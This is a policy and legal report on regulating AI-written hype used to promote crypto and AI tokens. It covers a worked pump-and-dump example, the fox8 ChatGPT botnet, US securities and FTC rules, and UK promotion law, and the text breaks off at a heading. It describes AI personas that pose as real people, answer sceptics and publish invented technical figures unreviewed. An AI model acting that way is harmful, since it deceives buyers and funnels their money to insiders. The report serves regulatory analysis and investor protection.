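# Regulating AI-generated technical hype used to promote crypto assets and AI tokens

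## How tokens are promoted and what language models change

A crypto asset, or token, is a digital unit of value that people can buy and sell. A blockchain records who owns it. Many computers keep copies of this shared ledger and follow common rules for adding entries, so no single company has to run it. A token's issuer is the person or group that creates it and first offers it. Most issuers describe their technology and plans in a document called a white paper. Under the European Union's main crypto law, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1114* (2023), a white paper must cover the project, the underlying technology, the holder's rights and the risks, but no authority approves it before publication.

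An AI token is a crypto asset whose sellers market it as tied to an AI service, network or agent (a program that carries out tasks on its own), whether or not the tie is real. The survey *Web3 × AI Agents* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025, since updated) counted 979 such tokens on 1 September 2026, with a combined market value of $16.03 billion. Ten of them accounted for more than half of that value. The median token was worth about $234,000, so a modest sum of money can move a typical token's price a long way.

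Much of the promotion takes place on social media. Finfluencers are people who discuss or promote investments to their followers there. IOSCO (2025), the international body of securities regulators, sorts them into registered professionals, unregistered people hired by financial firms, and unregistered people with no such tie. Most have no link to a registered firm. Some take payment for a recommendation, or own what they recommend, without telling their followers.

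Language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, are programs trained on vast quantities of text to produce human-like text. Tokens often sell on technical claims that few buyers can check, and a language model can produce such claims in bulk. The usual protections are disclosure of payments and holdings, disclaimers and risk warnings, and enforcement against people who lie. It is unclear whether these protect buyers when plausible technical text costs almost nothing to produce, and the answer depends partly on the kind of claim being made.

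### Three kinds of technical hype

Nodewright is a hypothetical token. Its issuer, a small company, advertises a decentralised network where volunteers earn tokens by lending their computers to train AI models. Real projects make similar offers, and some do what they advertise. Even specialists find the field hard to assess. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of how the two technologies fit together, acknowledges that observers can struggle to identify the real uses.

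Suppose the issuer posts, "Nodewright trains its models entirely on the blockchain, across 4,000 computers," when in fact one rented server does the work. An engineer could reject the first half of this false claim without inspecting anything. *Blockchain and Artificial Intelligence* (2024) explains that if training ran fully on a blockchain, every computer in the network would have to calculate and store every update to the model, which is infeasible at the scale of modern AI. The number of computers is harder to test, since an outsider would need the network's own records.

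The claim that "Nodewright's proprietary compression method cuts the cost of training by 90%" cannot be checked, because the issuer has published no code and no test, and has not named the method it used for comparison. Thais (2024), in *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures*, defines AI hype as performance claims and system descriptions that lack rigorous empirical or theoretical support. The 90% figure might be right, but by that standard the claim is already hype, and nobody has to disprove it first. Thais also points out that the work of checking such claims falls to consumers, regulators and outside researchers, who often have no access to the system.

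Suppose the issuer truthfully posts that computers on three continents trained a working language model over the network last month. Anyone can download the model. But Nodewright's customers pay by bank card and token holders get no share of the revenue, so the token's price could fall to zero even if the network thrived. The post is an irrelevant claim, meaning one that is true but has no bearing on the token's value. It would pass Thais's test because evidence supports it, so technical hype about tokens is a wider category than AI hype in Thais's sense.

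A project can have working code and a token that is worth little. Among 364 projects for which Shen and colleagues found both a token and public code, 107 had updated the code within the previous 180 days although their tokens were worth less than $1 million. A low price does not prove that a token has no claim on the product, but it does show that active engineering is not enough to hold the price up. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) cites an audit of AI tokens which concluded that most of them serve mainly for speculation, while the computing happens off the blockchain.

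### How promotion pays

Small tokens often trade through a pool, a program on the blockchain that holds a stock of the token and of another asset. *An Empirical Study of Market Inefficiencies in Uniswap and SushiSwap* (2022), which examined two large trading services that use such pools, notes that anyone can open a pool for any pair of assets. The depositor puts in equal values of both. Traders then buy from and sell to the pool, so each buyer doesn't have to be matched with a seller.

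If the pool holds *x* dollars and *y* tokens, the price of one token is *x*/*y*, and the product *x* × *y* must stay the same after every trade. A buyer adds dollars and removes tokens, so *x* rises, *y* falls and the price goes up. Because the product is constant, the price is proportional to the square of *x*. *Option Pricing on Automated Market Maker Tokens* (Maymin, 2026) gives an example in which a payment equal to 10% of the pool's dollars raises the price by 21% (1.1 × 1.1 = 1.21).

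Nodewright's pool starts with 100 million tokens and $100,000, which the issuer has put in. The issuer keeps another 200 million tokens and pays a promoter 10 million. The promoter's posts bring in buyers who spend $100,000. Then the promoter sells, and after the promoter the issuer. Leaving out trading fees, the pool goes through these states:

| Event | Tokens in pool | Dollars in pool | Price per token |
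|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 million | $100,000 | $0.001 |
| Buyers spend $100,000 and receive 50 million tokens | 50 million | $200,000 | $0.004 |
| Promoter sells 10 million for about $33,300 | 60 million | $166,700 | $0.0028 |
| Issuer sells 200 million for about $128,200 | 260 million | $38,500 | $0.00015 |

If the buyers sold all their tokens now, they would recover about $6,200 of their $100,000. They might not get even that, because the issuer opened the pool and can withdraw the remaining $38,500 unless it has locked the deposit. After subtracting its original deposit, the issuer would then be about $66,700 ahead and the promoter $33,300 ahead, which together equal the $100,000 the buyers paid in.

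At the peak, a website that multiplies the price by all 310 million tokens would show a project worth $1.24 million, though the pool never held more than $200,000. The order of the sales also matters. If the issuer had sold first, it would have received $160,000, and the promoter's 10 million tokens would have sold for about $1,500. Everyone who got tokens for free or nearly free therefore has a reason to sell early, and to keep others buying until then.

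Regulators call this pattern a pump-and-dump. People who hold a large amount of an asset push up its price, often with false or misleading information, and sell while it is rising. But the amount the promoter receives doesn't depend on why people buy. A false claim about 4,000 computers and a true one about a trained model bring in the same $33,300 if they attract the same money from buyers.

Selling pressure can also arise without fraud. Bittensor, a working network for AI services, is divided into subnets, each with a token that trades only in a pool of this kind. According to Maymin, the network keeps issuing new subnet tokens, with 41% going to the people who supply computing work, 41% to those who check it and their backers, and 18% to the subnet's owner. When the recipients sell, the price falls. So even an honest issuer depends on new buyers if its contributors need to sell tokens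 to pay their electricity bills.

### What language models change

Automated crypto promotion predates ChatGPT. *Charting the Landscape of Online Cryptocurrency Manipulation* (2020) examined 7,441 Twitter accounts that spread invitation links to crypto chat groups and classed 56.3% of them as deceptive. Many belonged to botnets, sets of automated accounts under common control, and most of those botnets promoted a single channel on the messaging service Telegram. Sharing a link requires no writing, but explaining why Nodewright's compression method beats its rivals used to require a person who knew the vocabulary or could copy it from someone who did.

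The best-documented early case of the change is fox8, a botnet of 1,140 Twitter accounts that Yang and Menczer (2023) named and described in *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet*. ChatGPT sometimes refused an instruction with a sentence containing the words "as an AI language model", and the botnet's operator carelessly let the accounts post the refusal as a tweet. Yang and Menczer searched for that phrase, which led them to three suspicious websites and then to every account that linked to them. Most of the accounts' most frequent hashtags concerned cryptocurrency or blockchains, as did most of the outside accounts they amplified.

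The most obvious difference is cost. In 2023, Yang and Menczer described access to such models as a way to produce large volumes of text at "nominal expense". The Nodewright pool shows how this affects promotion. Suppose a weak campaign draws only $1,000 from buyers. Selling the same tokens as before, the issuer and the promoter would together take about $900 more than if no buyer had come. Paying a copywriter $2,000 would make the campaign a loss, but it is profitable if the text costs a few dollars. So are the next fifty like it, for other tokens that no professional promoter would have bothered with.

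Language models also let promoters vary their posts. When a human team works from one script, the same sentences appear all over a platform, and readers and filters can spot them. A model can turn the claim about 4,000 computers into a beginner's guide, a mock engineering note and a complaint that the big laboratories are ignoring Nodewright, all in fluent technical language and with hardly a phrase in common. Thais noted in 2024 that language models could write coherent and convincing text that was false, including invented sources. This fluency deprives buyers of a rough but useful signal, since a post that used technical terms correctly once suggested that its author had at least studied the subject.

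Operators can also fake the people who discuss a token. Many fox8 accounts occasionally posted selfies, which the operator had taken from Instagram and other sites. The accounts followed one another in large numbers and exchanged replies and retweets, so each appeared to have an audience. On average, 36% of an account's posts were replies, and some of the accidental refusals suggest that the operator used ChatGPT to hold conversations. This matters particularly for technical hype, which sceptics can challenge by asking for evidence. When a sceptic asks where Nodewright's code is, a persona with a face and a posting history can answer within seconds, at length, and as often as the sceptic asks, so other readers see the sceptic outnumbered.

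It is hard to establish how common this has become. Yang and Menczer could not be sure that ChatGPT wrote everything the fox8 accounts posted, and they caught only an operator who had forgotten to filter out refusals. Botometer, a standard bot detector, missed nearly all of the accounts. In January 2026 Ki Young Ju, the founder of CryptoQuant, claimed that bots had written more than 7.7 million posts about crypto on X (formerly Twitter) in one day, according to Live Bitcoin News' *CryptoQuant Founder Calls Out X for Targeting Crypto Content Over Bots*, but this is one person's estimate. X's own actions are firmer evidence that the volume is large. The Block's *Kaito token plummets after X revises API policies* (2026) reported that X cut off apps that pay users to post that same month, and that its head of product blamed them for "AI slop & reply spam". In July X removed 42,000 chatbot accounts,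 according to The News International's *X removes 42,000 AI chatbot accounts, wins praise from users* (2026).

Language models make promotional text easier to produce, but they don't change how the pool sets a token's price. To profit from a promotion, someone must still hold tokens beforehand and sell them afterwards, or take payment from a person who does. The blockchain records those transfers, though by account address and not by name. More text also doesn't give buyers more money to spend. Shen and colleagues followed 275 AI-agent tokens from April 2025 to September 2026 and found that their combined value fell by 36% while new tokens kept appearing.

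### Four speakers

The same sentence about Nodewright's 4,000 computers can reach a buyer from four sources, and the law treats them differently.

The issuer knows whether the computers exist, wrote the white paper, and holds most of the tokens. It is also the easiest of the four to connect with the claim. European law requires the first page of the white paper to state that the offeror (usually the issuer) is solely responsible for the content.

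A paid influencer may not know whether the computers exist, but does know about the payment of 10 million tokens. For the influencer, the main legal question is whether the audience learns of that payment. Being paid in tokens also makes the influencer a holder, with a reason to sell before the followers do.

An unpaid holder who bought Nodewright early and promotes it out of belief has no payment to disclose, yet gains from each new buyer just as the influencer does. IOSCO treats an undisclosed holding as a conflict of interest, as it does an undisclosed fee. The holder's posts may also have little effect on how US authorities classify the token. The authorities test whether there is an investment contract, in which buyers put money into a common enterprise and expect profit from other people's efforts. Mondaq's *The SEC's New Framework for Crypto Assets Under Howey* explains that, under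 the interpretation the US Securities and Exchange Commission issued in March 2026, promises that come only from unaffiliated third parties do not count in that test unless the issuer authorised them. Whether the holder may spread falsehoods about the token is a separate question from how it is classified.

The last speaker is an automated account that somebody else runs. Software cannot pay a fine, so any duty has to fall on the operator or whoever hired the operator. *Agents in the Wild* (2026) found crypto keywords in 55.5% of 137,485 posts on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026. The most active crypto posters belonged to coordinated clusters, and the same families of agents kept appearing, which suggests a small number of operators. In a later and larger sample, *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (Ayan, 2026) classed 62.8% of 2.19 million posts as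 agents carrying out commands to create tokens rather than trying to persuade anyone.

People who encounter a Nodewright persona on X cannot tell who operates it. If the issuer does, the persona's claims are the issuer's own. The operator might equally be the paid influencer, running many personas under a contract that mentioned only one account, or an unpaid token holder with a chatbot subscription.

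## United States law on false claims about tokens

Buyers of the Nodewright token have much stronger rights if the issuer sold it as a security. Anyone who sells securities to the public must either register the offering with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and publish detailed disclosures, or qualify for an exemption. When an issuer does neither, section 12(a)(1) of the Securities Act of 1933 lets buyers return the securities and recover the price. They generally have only a year to sue, but they don't need to prove that a claim was false, who wrote it or what the writer knew. Those points can be hard to prove when a machine writes the text.

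### The investment contract test

Congress's list of securities includes stocks, bonds and many other instruments. Disputes about tokens usually concern one of these, the investment contract, which Congress left undefined. The Supreme Court defined it in *SEC v. W.J. Howey Co.* (1946). The sellers in that case offered strips of a Florida citrus grove along with service contracts, under which they managed the land and gave the buyers a share of the profits. The Court held that the land and the service contract together were a security, although land alone is not.

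The "efforts of others" element of this *Howey* test is the hardest to apply to tokens. Lower courts have held that these must be managerial efforts on which the venture's success depends, so routine administration doesn't count. Suppose Nodewright's issuer sells tokens to pay for a network it hasn't built yet, and tells buyers that the price will rise when the network opens. That sale would probably meet the test, because the buyers have put in money, will gain or lose together, and are relying on the issuer's engineers.

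The SEC and CFTC's *Application of the Federal Securities Laws to Certain Types of Crypto Assets* (March 2026) explains how the SEC applies the *Howey* test to tokens. The CFTC, or Commodity Futures Trading Commission, regulates futures and other derivatives and can also pursue fraud in ordinary commodity sales. It committed to following the same interpretation. Courts must still follow *Howey* and may read it differently, but the SEC has committed to using this interpretation in its own enforcement.

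The SEC sorts crypto assets into five categories:

- Digital commodities have a technical use in a working blockchain system and draw their value from that system and from supply and demand. The SEC names 16 leading examples, including Bitcoin, Ether and Solana.
- Digital collectibles include artworks and meme coins, which are tokens based on a joke, character or trend.
- Digital tools do a practical job, such as serving as a ticket or a membership.
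- Stablecoins aim to keep a steady value against something like the dollar.
- Digital securities are conventional securities, such as shares, in the form of a token.

Commodities, collectibles and tools are not themselves securities, stablecoins may be, and digital securities always are. AI tokens could fall into several of these categories. If Nodewright's customers had to pay for computing in tokens and the network worked, the token would resemble a digital commodity. A token with a robot mascot and no product is probably a meme coin. A token that paid holders a share of Nodewright's revenue would be a digital security.

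To count as a commodity, a token needs a "functional" system, where people can use the token as its designers programmed. SEC staff added in November 2026 that the system need not be decentralised, so a person or group can have operational, economic or voting control over it. These staff FAQ answers have no legal force, as NewsBTC's *SEC Updates Crypto-Asset FAQs as Firms Seek Clarity on Federal Securities Rules* (2026) pointed out.

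### When promotion creates a security

A token that is not a security can still be sold through an investment contract, as the citrus land was in SEC v. W.J. Howey Co. According to the SEC and CFTC, this happens when the issuer attracts money by promising managerial work from which buyers would reasonably expect to profit. The promise must come from the issuer, which here includes the affiliates and agents of an issuer or promoter. An outsider's promise counts only if the issuer authorised it or colluded with the outsider, and only if it reached the buyers.

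A promise made after a sale can't turn that sale into an investment contract. A promise counts when it appears in a contract, a white paper, a regulatory filing, a private message from the issuer, or a website or official account that the issuer regularly uses. Whether a promise made elsewhere counts depends on how widely it spread and how the issuer usually communicates.

Whether technical hype creates an investment contract may depend most on how detailed it is. A business plan with milestones, dates, staff, funding and an explanation of how holders will profit probably creates one, while a vague promise with no workable plan probably does not. Nodewright's issuer has probably sold a security if it publishes a budget and a launch date, but probably hasn't if it posts only that "Nodewright will change AI forever".

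This has some logic, since a boast gives a reasonable buyer little ground for expecting profit. But an issuer that follows the SEC's encouragement to describe its plans in detail may incur registration duties that a vaguer rival avoids. Language models make it easier to stay vague, because they can produce large amounts of enthusiastic technical prose that commits the issuer to nothing.

Technical hype also often concerns the present, while the SEC's analysis depends on promises of future work. "Nodewright trains its models across 4,000 computers" is a claim about what already exists. It might make an accompanying promise more believable by suggesting that the issuer can deliver, but without such a promise, even a plain lie about the network might not make the token sale a securities offering.

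In footnote 88 of the interpretation, the SEC states that its account of which promises count in classifying a token does not define the scope of the antifraud provisions. A third party's lie can therefore be securities fraud even if it played no part in the classification. However, the antifraud provisions require a security, so they don't apply to anyone's lies about a token if the issuer never made a qualifying promise and the token is not otherwise a security.

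An investment contract ends when the issuer has done the promised work, or when buyers can no longer reasonably expect it to, for instance because it has publicly abandoned the project. An issuer that promised "decentralisation" has kept that promise once it meets its own earlier description of the term. People who buy from other holders, as in Nodewright's pool, are buying a security only while they can reasonably expect the issuer's promises to remain connected to the token. The issuer stays liable for lies it told while the contract existed, and for any failure to register.

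### The rules against deception

Several federal rules punish deception directly, and some apply whether or not a token is a security.

| Rule | What it covers | State of mind required | Applies to a token sold without any security? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Securities Act, section 17(a) | Fraud and misleading statements in offers and sales | Negligence is enough for two of its three parts | No |
| Securities Act, section 17(b) | Undisclosed payment for promotion | None mentioned in the text | No |
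| SEC Rule 10b-5 | Deception in connection with a purchase or sale | Intent, or in most courts recklessness | No |
| CFTC Rule 180.1 | Deception in connection with a commodity sale | Intent or recklessness | Yes, if it is a commodity |
| FTC Act, section 5 | Unfair or deceptive business practices | None | Yes |
| FTC rule on reviews and testimonials (2024) | Fake reviews, testimonials and followers | Varies by offence | Yes, if the post is a review or testimonial |

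Section 17(b) is the federal rule against touting. Anyone who describes a security in return for payment from an issuer, underwriter or dealer must disclose the payment and its amount, even if the description is true. The payment can be in tokens. The section lists no other payers, so it may not cover a promoter hired by a large holder.

Rule 10b-5 prohibits fraudulent schemes, untrue statements of material fact, and half-truths, which are statements that mislead by omission. The Supreme Court confirmed in *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024) that silence alone doesn't breach the ban on misleading statements. An issuer that truthfully posts that its network has trained a working model, and adds that token holders should benefit, may be telling a half-truth if it omits that they get no share of revenue. A post that reports only the training is much harder to challenge. Private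 investors can sue under the rule, but they must also prove that they relied on the deception and that it caused their loss.

Rule 180.1, which the CFTC modelled on Rule 10b-5, covers ordinary sales of commodities as well as futures. The SEC and CFTC note that almost any non-security crypto asset could meet the statutory definition of a commodity. The CFTC can therefore pursue someone who lies to sell Nodewright tokens, but it doesn't supervise such sales in advance. Rule 180.1 also has no equivalent of section 17(b), so a promoter has to disclose a payment only where silence would make some other statement misleading.

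The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, enforces section 5 of the FTC Act. The agency treats a claim as deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decision, and it expects advertisers to have a reasonable basis for any objective claim before they make it. This requirement makes section 5 unusually well suited to claims that nobody can check. Advertising Nodewright's 90% saving would be unlawful if the issuer had never tested it, even if the figure later proved right.

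The FTC's Endorsement Guides explain how section 5 applies to influencers. A promoter must clearly disclose any connection with the seller that the audience wouldn't expect and that could affect how much they trust the endorsement. Unlike section 17(b), the Guides don't require the promoter to disclose how much they received. The FTC revised the Guides in 2023 to include endorsers who only appear to be real people, a description that fits an AI persona. The Guides don't have the force of law, so the FTC still has to prove a breach of section 5.

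Since October 2024 a separate FTC rule has prohibited businesses from creating or selling testimonials by people who don't exist. It also prohibits them from buying such testimonials, or fake followers to exaggerate their influence, if they knew or should have known that these were fake. A network like fox8, with stolen selfies and accounts that follow one another, resembles the conduct the FTC meant to ban, although a post about a token is covered only if it qualifies as a testimonial by a supposed customer. Penalties can exceed $50,000 per violation if the business knew, or should have realised, that the rule banned its conduct. Section 5 alone is weaker because the Supreme Court held in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021) that the FTC could not use its usual court procedure to recover consumers' money, which left it with slower routes.

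State law fills some of the gaps. States have their own securities statutes, and their consumer protection statutes often resemble section 5 but allow buyers to sue. New York's Martin Act covers commodities as well as securities, and the state's attorney general can win a civil case without proving intent. Since 2019, California has banned the use of bots to sell goods or services with the intent to mislead people into thinking they are dealing with a human. This ban would cover token sales only if a court accepted that a token is a good or service. Federal prosecutors can also charge wire fraud, which requires a scheme to obtain money or property by deception but does not require the token to be a security.

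So even if Nodewright's token sale involves no security, lying about the network is still illegal. Apart from the right to undo an unregistered sale, the most important protection buyers lose is section 17(b), the only federal rule that requires token promoters to publish how much they are paid.

### Who makes a machine-written statement

Rule 10b-5 makes it unlawful to "make" an untrue statement. In *Janus Capital Group v. First Derivative Traders* (2011), the Supreme Court held that the maker is whoever has ultimate authority over the statement, including its content and whether to communicate it. The Court compared someone who drafts a statement for another person to a speechwriter. The person who delivers a speech is responsible for it, even if the speechwriter chose every word.

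On this reasoning, a language model is like the speechwriter, and the maker of the statement is the person who decides to publish it. An issuer therefore can't avoid responsibility by showing that ChatGPT wrote its white paper. The company that built the model doesn't make the statement, because it doesn't control whether a Nodewright advertisement appears.

This scheme is harder to apply to an agent that posts without anyone's approval. The operator probably kept control over whether anything appeared, because it chose the instructions, connected the agent to the account and could have disconnected it, though it might argue that it never had authority over a sentence it hadn't seen. The case for control is weaker if several people can instruct the agent, or if the operator has given up the means of stopping it.

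In *Lorenzo v. SEC* (2019), the Court narrowed the gap that *Janus* left for people who knowingly pass on someone else's lie. Francis Lorenzo, an investment banker, emailed investors false statements that his boss had supplied. The Court held that although Lorenzo was not the statements' maker, sending them with intent to defraud could violate the parts of Rule 10b-5 that prohibit fraudulent schemes and practices. An influencer who knowingly reposts a bot's false claim about 4,000 computers is in a similar position, as is a contractor who runs the accounts while the issuer controls the text.

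When an issuer sells tokens as securities, it may not matter much who wrote a false claim about them. Section 17(a)(2) of the Securities Act prohibits obtaining money by means of an untrue statement, whether or not the seller made it. Generally, only the government can enforce this section.

### What the operator must have known

Suppose the operator asks a model for fifty posts praising Nodewright's network and supplies no facts. The model's output includes the made-up claim about 4,000 computers. The posts are published without anyone reading them, so nobody knows about that particular falsehood or intends it.

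Rule 10b-5 requires scienter, an intent to deceive. Most federal courts also accept recklessness, which they commonly describe as an extreme departure from ordinary care that creates an obvious danger of misleading people. The CFTC's Rule 180.1 explicitly covers recklessness. The argument for recklessness is strong here because the operator knew that it had supplied no facts and that language models invent them, yet it published specific figures to people who might buy.

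Careless operators are harder to pursue. An issuer might give the model an accurate technical document, and an employee skimming the output might miss one wrong number. That looks like negligence, which Rule 10b-5 and Rule 180.1 don't cover. Section 17(a) covers negligence in part, as the Supreme Court held in *Aaron v. SEC* (1980), but only for securities. Outside securities law, section 5 of the FTC Act and some state statutes are the most useful because they don't require proof of intent to mislead.

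Automation can also keep promoters from learning that their claims are false. If a sceptic replies that the network runs on one server, a human promoter who reads the reply and still repeats the original claim is in serious legal trouble. If a bot handles all the replies, the warning may never reach a person. Courts are unlikely to let an operator benefit from deliberately avoiding the truth, but a plaintiff must show that the avoidance was deliberate or that the risk was obvious.

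Automation leaves records that can help prove intent. A prompt such as "invent an impressive number of computers" would be better evidence than prosecutors usually find in marketing copy, and a log can show which drafts a person opened. Investigators can use these records only if they identify the operator and obtain the records before they disappear.

### Exaggeration too vague to be unlawful

US courts tolerate some sales talk, which they call puffery. In securities cases, a false statement can lead to liability only if it is material, meaning that a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. "Nodewright is the future of AI" is too vague to be material or to be proved false, while "Nodewright cuts the cost of training by 90%" is specific enough to test. "Nodewright is far more efficient than its rivals" is a less clear case, and a court would consider what else the issuer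 had told buyers about efficiency.

Adding "we believe" to a claim doesn't always protect an issuer from liability. In *Omnicare* (2015), a case about statements in registered offerings, the Supreme Court held that an opinion can mislead if the speaker doesn't hold it, if it contains a false fact, or if it omits facts about its basis that a reasonable investor would expect. Several appeals courts have applied this reasoning to Rule 10b-5. An issuer that says it believes its method is the cheapest available, but has never compared it with another, may have misled buyers about the basis for that opinion.

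Vagueness protects a promoter by making an investment contract less likely under the March 2026 interpretation and any remaining fraud claim harder to prove. A promoter can tell a language model to avoid figures, dates and named rivals while keeping the technical vocabulary. The resulting text may impress a buyer who doesn't know the field, yet contain no claims that a court could test.

### How the rules apply to each speaker

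Nodewright's issuer faces the most rules. It is responsible for its white paper and official posts, it may have sold an unregistered security, and it needs evidence for its performance claims. If it secretly runs AI personas, presenting them as independent customers is also deceptive. Promises made through those personas can help establish an investment contract because the issuer authorised them, but someone must first prove that the issuer runs the accounts.

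The paid influencer must disclose the 10 million tokens if the tokens came with a security, and otherwise must disclose the connection to the issuer. Under *Pinter v. Dahl* (1988), people who solicit purchases of an unregistered security for their own financial gain can count as sellers, so buyers may be able to recover their money from the influencer too. An influencer who sincerely repeats the issuer's false figure lacks the state of mind required for liability under Rule 10b-5. Under the Endorsement Guides, however, the influencer may be liable for a claim that they should have known was deceptive. They may also be liable for a performance claim that the issuer never approved and that goes beyond their own experience, which a model writing their posts could easily add.

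Token holders who aren't paid to promote a token have the fewest duties. Section 17(b) applies only when there is a payment, and the FTC's disclosure duty depends on a connection with the seller, which owning a token doesn't by itself establish. The general fraud rules still prohibit lying deliberately to raise the price. But a holder who believes whatever a chatbot writes about Nodewright, and posts it fifty times a day, may break none of the federal rules.

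An automated account adds no duties of its own to these, and if nobody can find its operator, the existing ones protect no one.

### Regulation Crypto Assets

In August 2026 the SEC proposed *Regulation Crypto Assets*, a lighter regime for token sales that involve investment contracts. An issuer could raise up to $5 million over four years through a startup exemption, or up to $75 million in any 12 months through a fundraising exemption. The antifraud rules would still apply. Michael, Drylewski and colleagues (2026), in *SEC's Regulation Crypto Assets Is a Major Step Toward Clarity*, explain that the SEC would review fundraising documents before sales but not startup disclosures, which the issuer would post on its own website. Under the fundraising exemption, but not the startup exemption, non-wealthy investors could put no more than 10% of their income or net worth, whichever is greater,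 into an offering.

Issuers using either exemption would have to describe ten subjects:

1. the terms of the investment contract, including the issuer's promises and its progress on them
2. the offering and how the issuer will use the money
3. the token
4. managers, related persons and conflicts of interest
5. the network and the plan for developing it
6. security and source code
7. the token's supply, allocation and release schedule
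8. governance
9. the wider ecosystem of users and infrastructure
10. specific risks, without generalised statements

Under the proposal, the SEC would require issuers to use clear language without relying too heavily on jargon, and to separate clearly what exists from what they plan. Their disclosures would also have to match their white papers and official social media posts. Nodewright's issuer could not describe one rented server in its disclosures while advertising 4,000 computers on X.

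The 90% claim would be safer. The issuer would have to describe the material aspects of its network, but the proposal doesn't require a benchmark or an independent test. It would have to link to its source code only if it had already made the code public, and could leave out information it didn't know and couldn't reasonably obtain. The rules on style offer little protection either, since a language model can write plain, specific prose as easily as jargon.

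Disclosure about insiders might help buyers more. The SEC counts promoters, consultants and contractors as related persons, along with founders, employees and their immediate families. The issuer would have to describe their holdings, their conflicts of interest and any limits on when they may sell. A buyer could then learn before buying that the issuer holds 200 million tokens and the promoter 10 million. But that information would be on the issuer's website, and the buyer might see only the promoter's post. The issuer also could not use the exemptions if it, a promoter or anyone paid to solicit buyers had a relevant fraud conviction or sanction, unless the event was an older one covered by an exception and the issuer disclosed it.

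The final part of the proposal is a safe harbour for issuers that certify they have completed or permanently stopped their essential managerial work. The SEC would then treat the token as no longer subject to an investment contract. The certificate would take effect on filing, without review, though the SEC could challenge it later. States could no longer require registration of these offerings but could still prosecute fraud, as Fintech and Digital Assets' *SEC Proposes Tailored Exemptions for Cryptoasset Offerings* (2026) noted. They also could not require registration of some resales by ordinary holders, according to Debevoise's *No Small Token* (2026).

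The public comment period closed on 20 October 2026, and the rules were still a proposal in late November. On 24 November, senators Elizabeth Warren, Chris Van Hollen and Tina Smith asked the SEC to withdraw them (Ishtiaque, 2026, *US Senators Warn SEC's Crypto Proposal Could Weaken Securities Laws and Oversight*).

### The CLARITY Act and the case for clearer limits

Congress has been considering a broader change, the Digital Asset Market Clarity Act, or CLARITY Act. The bill would create a comprehensive framework for crypto assets and move much of the regulatory power from the SEC to the CFTC, according to Venable's *SEC Proposes New Crypto Rules Called "Regulation Crypto Assets"* (2026). A motion to take up the bill failed in the Senate on 15 September 2026, as NPR's *A Trump-backed crypto bill just suffered a bruising defeat in the Senate* (2026) reported. The vote was 49 to 50, and the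 bill was still awaiting further action on 22 October, according to EconoTimes' *Senate Vote Leaves CLARITY Act Pending as Lummis Cites Custody Rules* (2026). Without a statute, the SEC's approach rests on an interpretation and a proposal that a later commission could reverse. SEC chair Paul Atkins has said that Congress must provide a durable framework, according to EconoTimes' *SEC Sets Oct. 20 Deadline for Comments on Crypto Offering Plan* (2026).

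Ripple and Chainlink, two blockchain companies, urged the SEC to turn its approach into binding rules soon, according to EconoTimes' *Ripple Urges SEC to Finalize Crypto Proposal With Trading Clarifications* (2026). Michael and colleagues, lawyers at the firm Skadden, argue that the *Howey* test can be unworkable because it depends on what purchasers have in mind, which is rarely the same for all of them. The SEC says its existing disclosure rules suit company shares but often fail to produce information that token buyers need, such as how many tokens may exist and who can change the code. It also warns that legal uncertainty may drive issuers to places abroad with weaker protection.

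This argument has some merit even from a buyer's point of view. An issuer that fears its plan will turn its token into an unregistered security has a reason to publish as little as possible. An affordable exemption would let it lawfully make detailed promises, which are easier to check and enforce.

The advocacy group Public Citizen asked the SEC to withdraw the proposal, warning that it would weaken safeguards for retail investors. The law firm Davis Polk objects that when an issuer leaves, third parties would have no independent way to verify its certificate. The certificate could greatly affect promotion, because once the investment contract ends, an influencer hired the next day would no longer have to disclose the fee under section 17(b), and the CFTC, the FTC and the states would have to police later lies about the network. The safe harbour wouldn't stop private buyers from arguing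 in court, at their own expense, that the token was still a security.

Another gap concerns sales by insiders. The venture capital firm a16z and the exchange Coinbase, both of which favour tailored crypto rules, recommended limiting such sales until a project matures, according to the SEC. The SEC proposed only that issuers disclose any limits they choose to set. It also asked the public whether to require insiders to hold their tokens for a year or until the project reaches certain milestones. A one-year holding period would have prevented Nodewright's issuer and promoter from selling into the demand that the promotion created, regardless of what the posts claimed or whether a person or an AI wrote them.

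## British, European and other rules on crypto promotion

Apart from registration requirements, US rules mostly punish promoters after they have lied or concealed a payment. Other governments try to control promotion earlier. Britain limits who may promote a crypto asset. The European Union makes issuers publish a white paper and requires their advertising to match it. Australia licenses people who give financial advice, Indonesia has adopted certification, and Spain has required advance notice of large campaigns. The European Union has also begun to require labels on some AI-generated text.

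### Britain: permission to promote

Section 21 of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 restricts financial promotions, which are invitations or inducements to invest that someone communicates in the course of business. Since 8 October 2023 the restriction has covered most tradable tokens, and it would cover Nodewright's. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), Britain's financial regulator, recognises four lawful routes:

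- A firm that the FCA has authorised makes the promotion.
- An authorised firm approves the promotion, and someone else makes it.
- A crypto firm that has registered with the FCA under the money-laundering rules makes the promotion.
- The promotion fits an exemption, such as the one for messages to investment professionals.

Any other promotion is a crime punishable by up to two years in prison, an unlimited fine or both, according to the FCA's *Cryptoasset financial promotions and fiat-to-crypto on/off ramp services*. Crypto promoters can't use two exemptions available for other investments, one for wealthy people and one for self-certified sophisticated investors (Reed Smith, *FCA’s policy statement on financial promotion rules for cryptoassets*, 2023). Nodewright's issuer therefore couldn't avoid the rules by asking readers to certify that they are wealthy.

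If the issuer advertised in Britain without using one of these routes, it would commit an offence even if all its claims were true, so a prosecutor wouldn't have to check the number of computers in the network or the 90% saving. It wouldn't matter whether a person or a language model wrote the advertisement. The FCA's *Finalised guidance on financial promotions on social media* (2024) describes the regulator's rules as technology neutral and explains that a person who causes a communication is treated like one who makes it. The restriction also covers posts from abroad that can have an effect in Britain.

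The firm that makes or approves a promotion, rather than the FCA, must review it in advance and ensure that it is fair, clear and not misleading. An approving firm must also monitor a promotion for as long as it runs and obtain confirmation every three months that nothing material has changed.

These duties make it hard to use a language model the way the fox8 operator did. The FCA expects each post to comply on its own, so a promoter can't get approval for one post about Nodewright and then let a model produce fifty variations. A competent person has to read each variation before anyone can lawfully publish it. If the promoter changes approved text without permission, the approving firm may no longer be responsible for it, and the promoter is probably breaking the law.

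### Warnings, waiting and tests for British buyers

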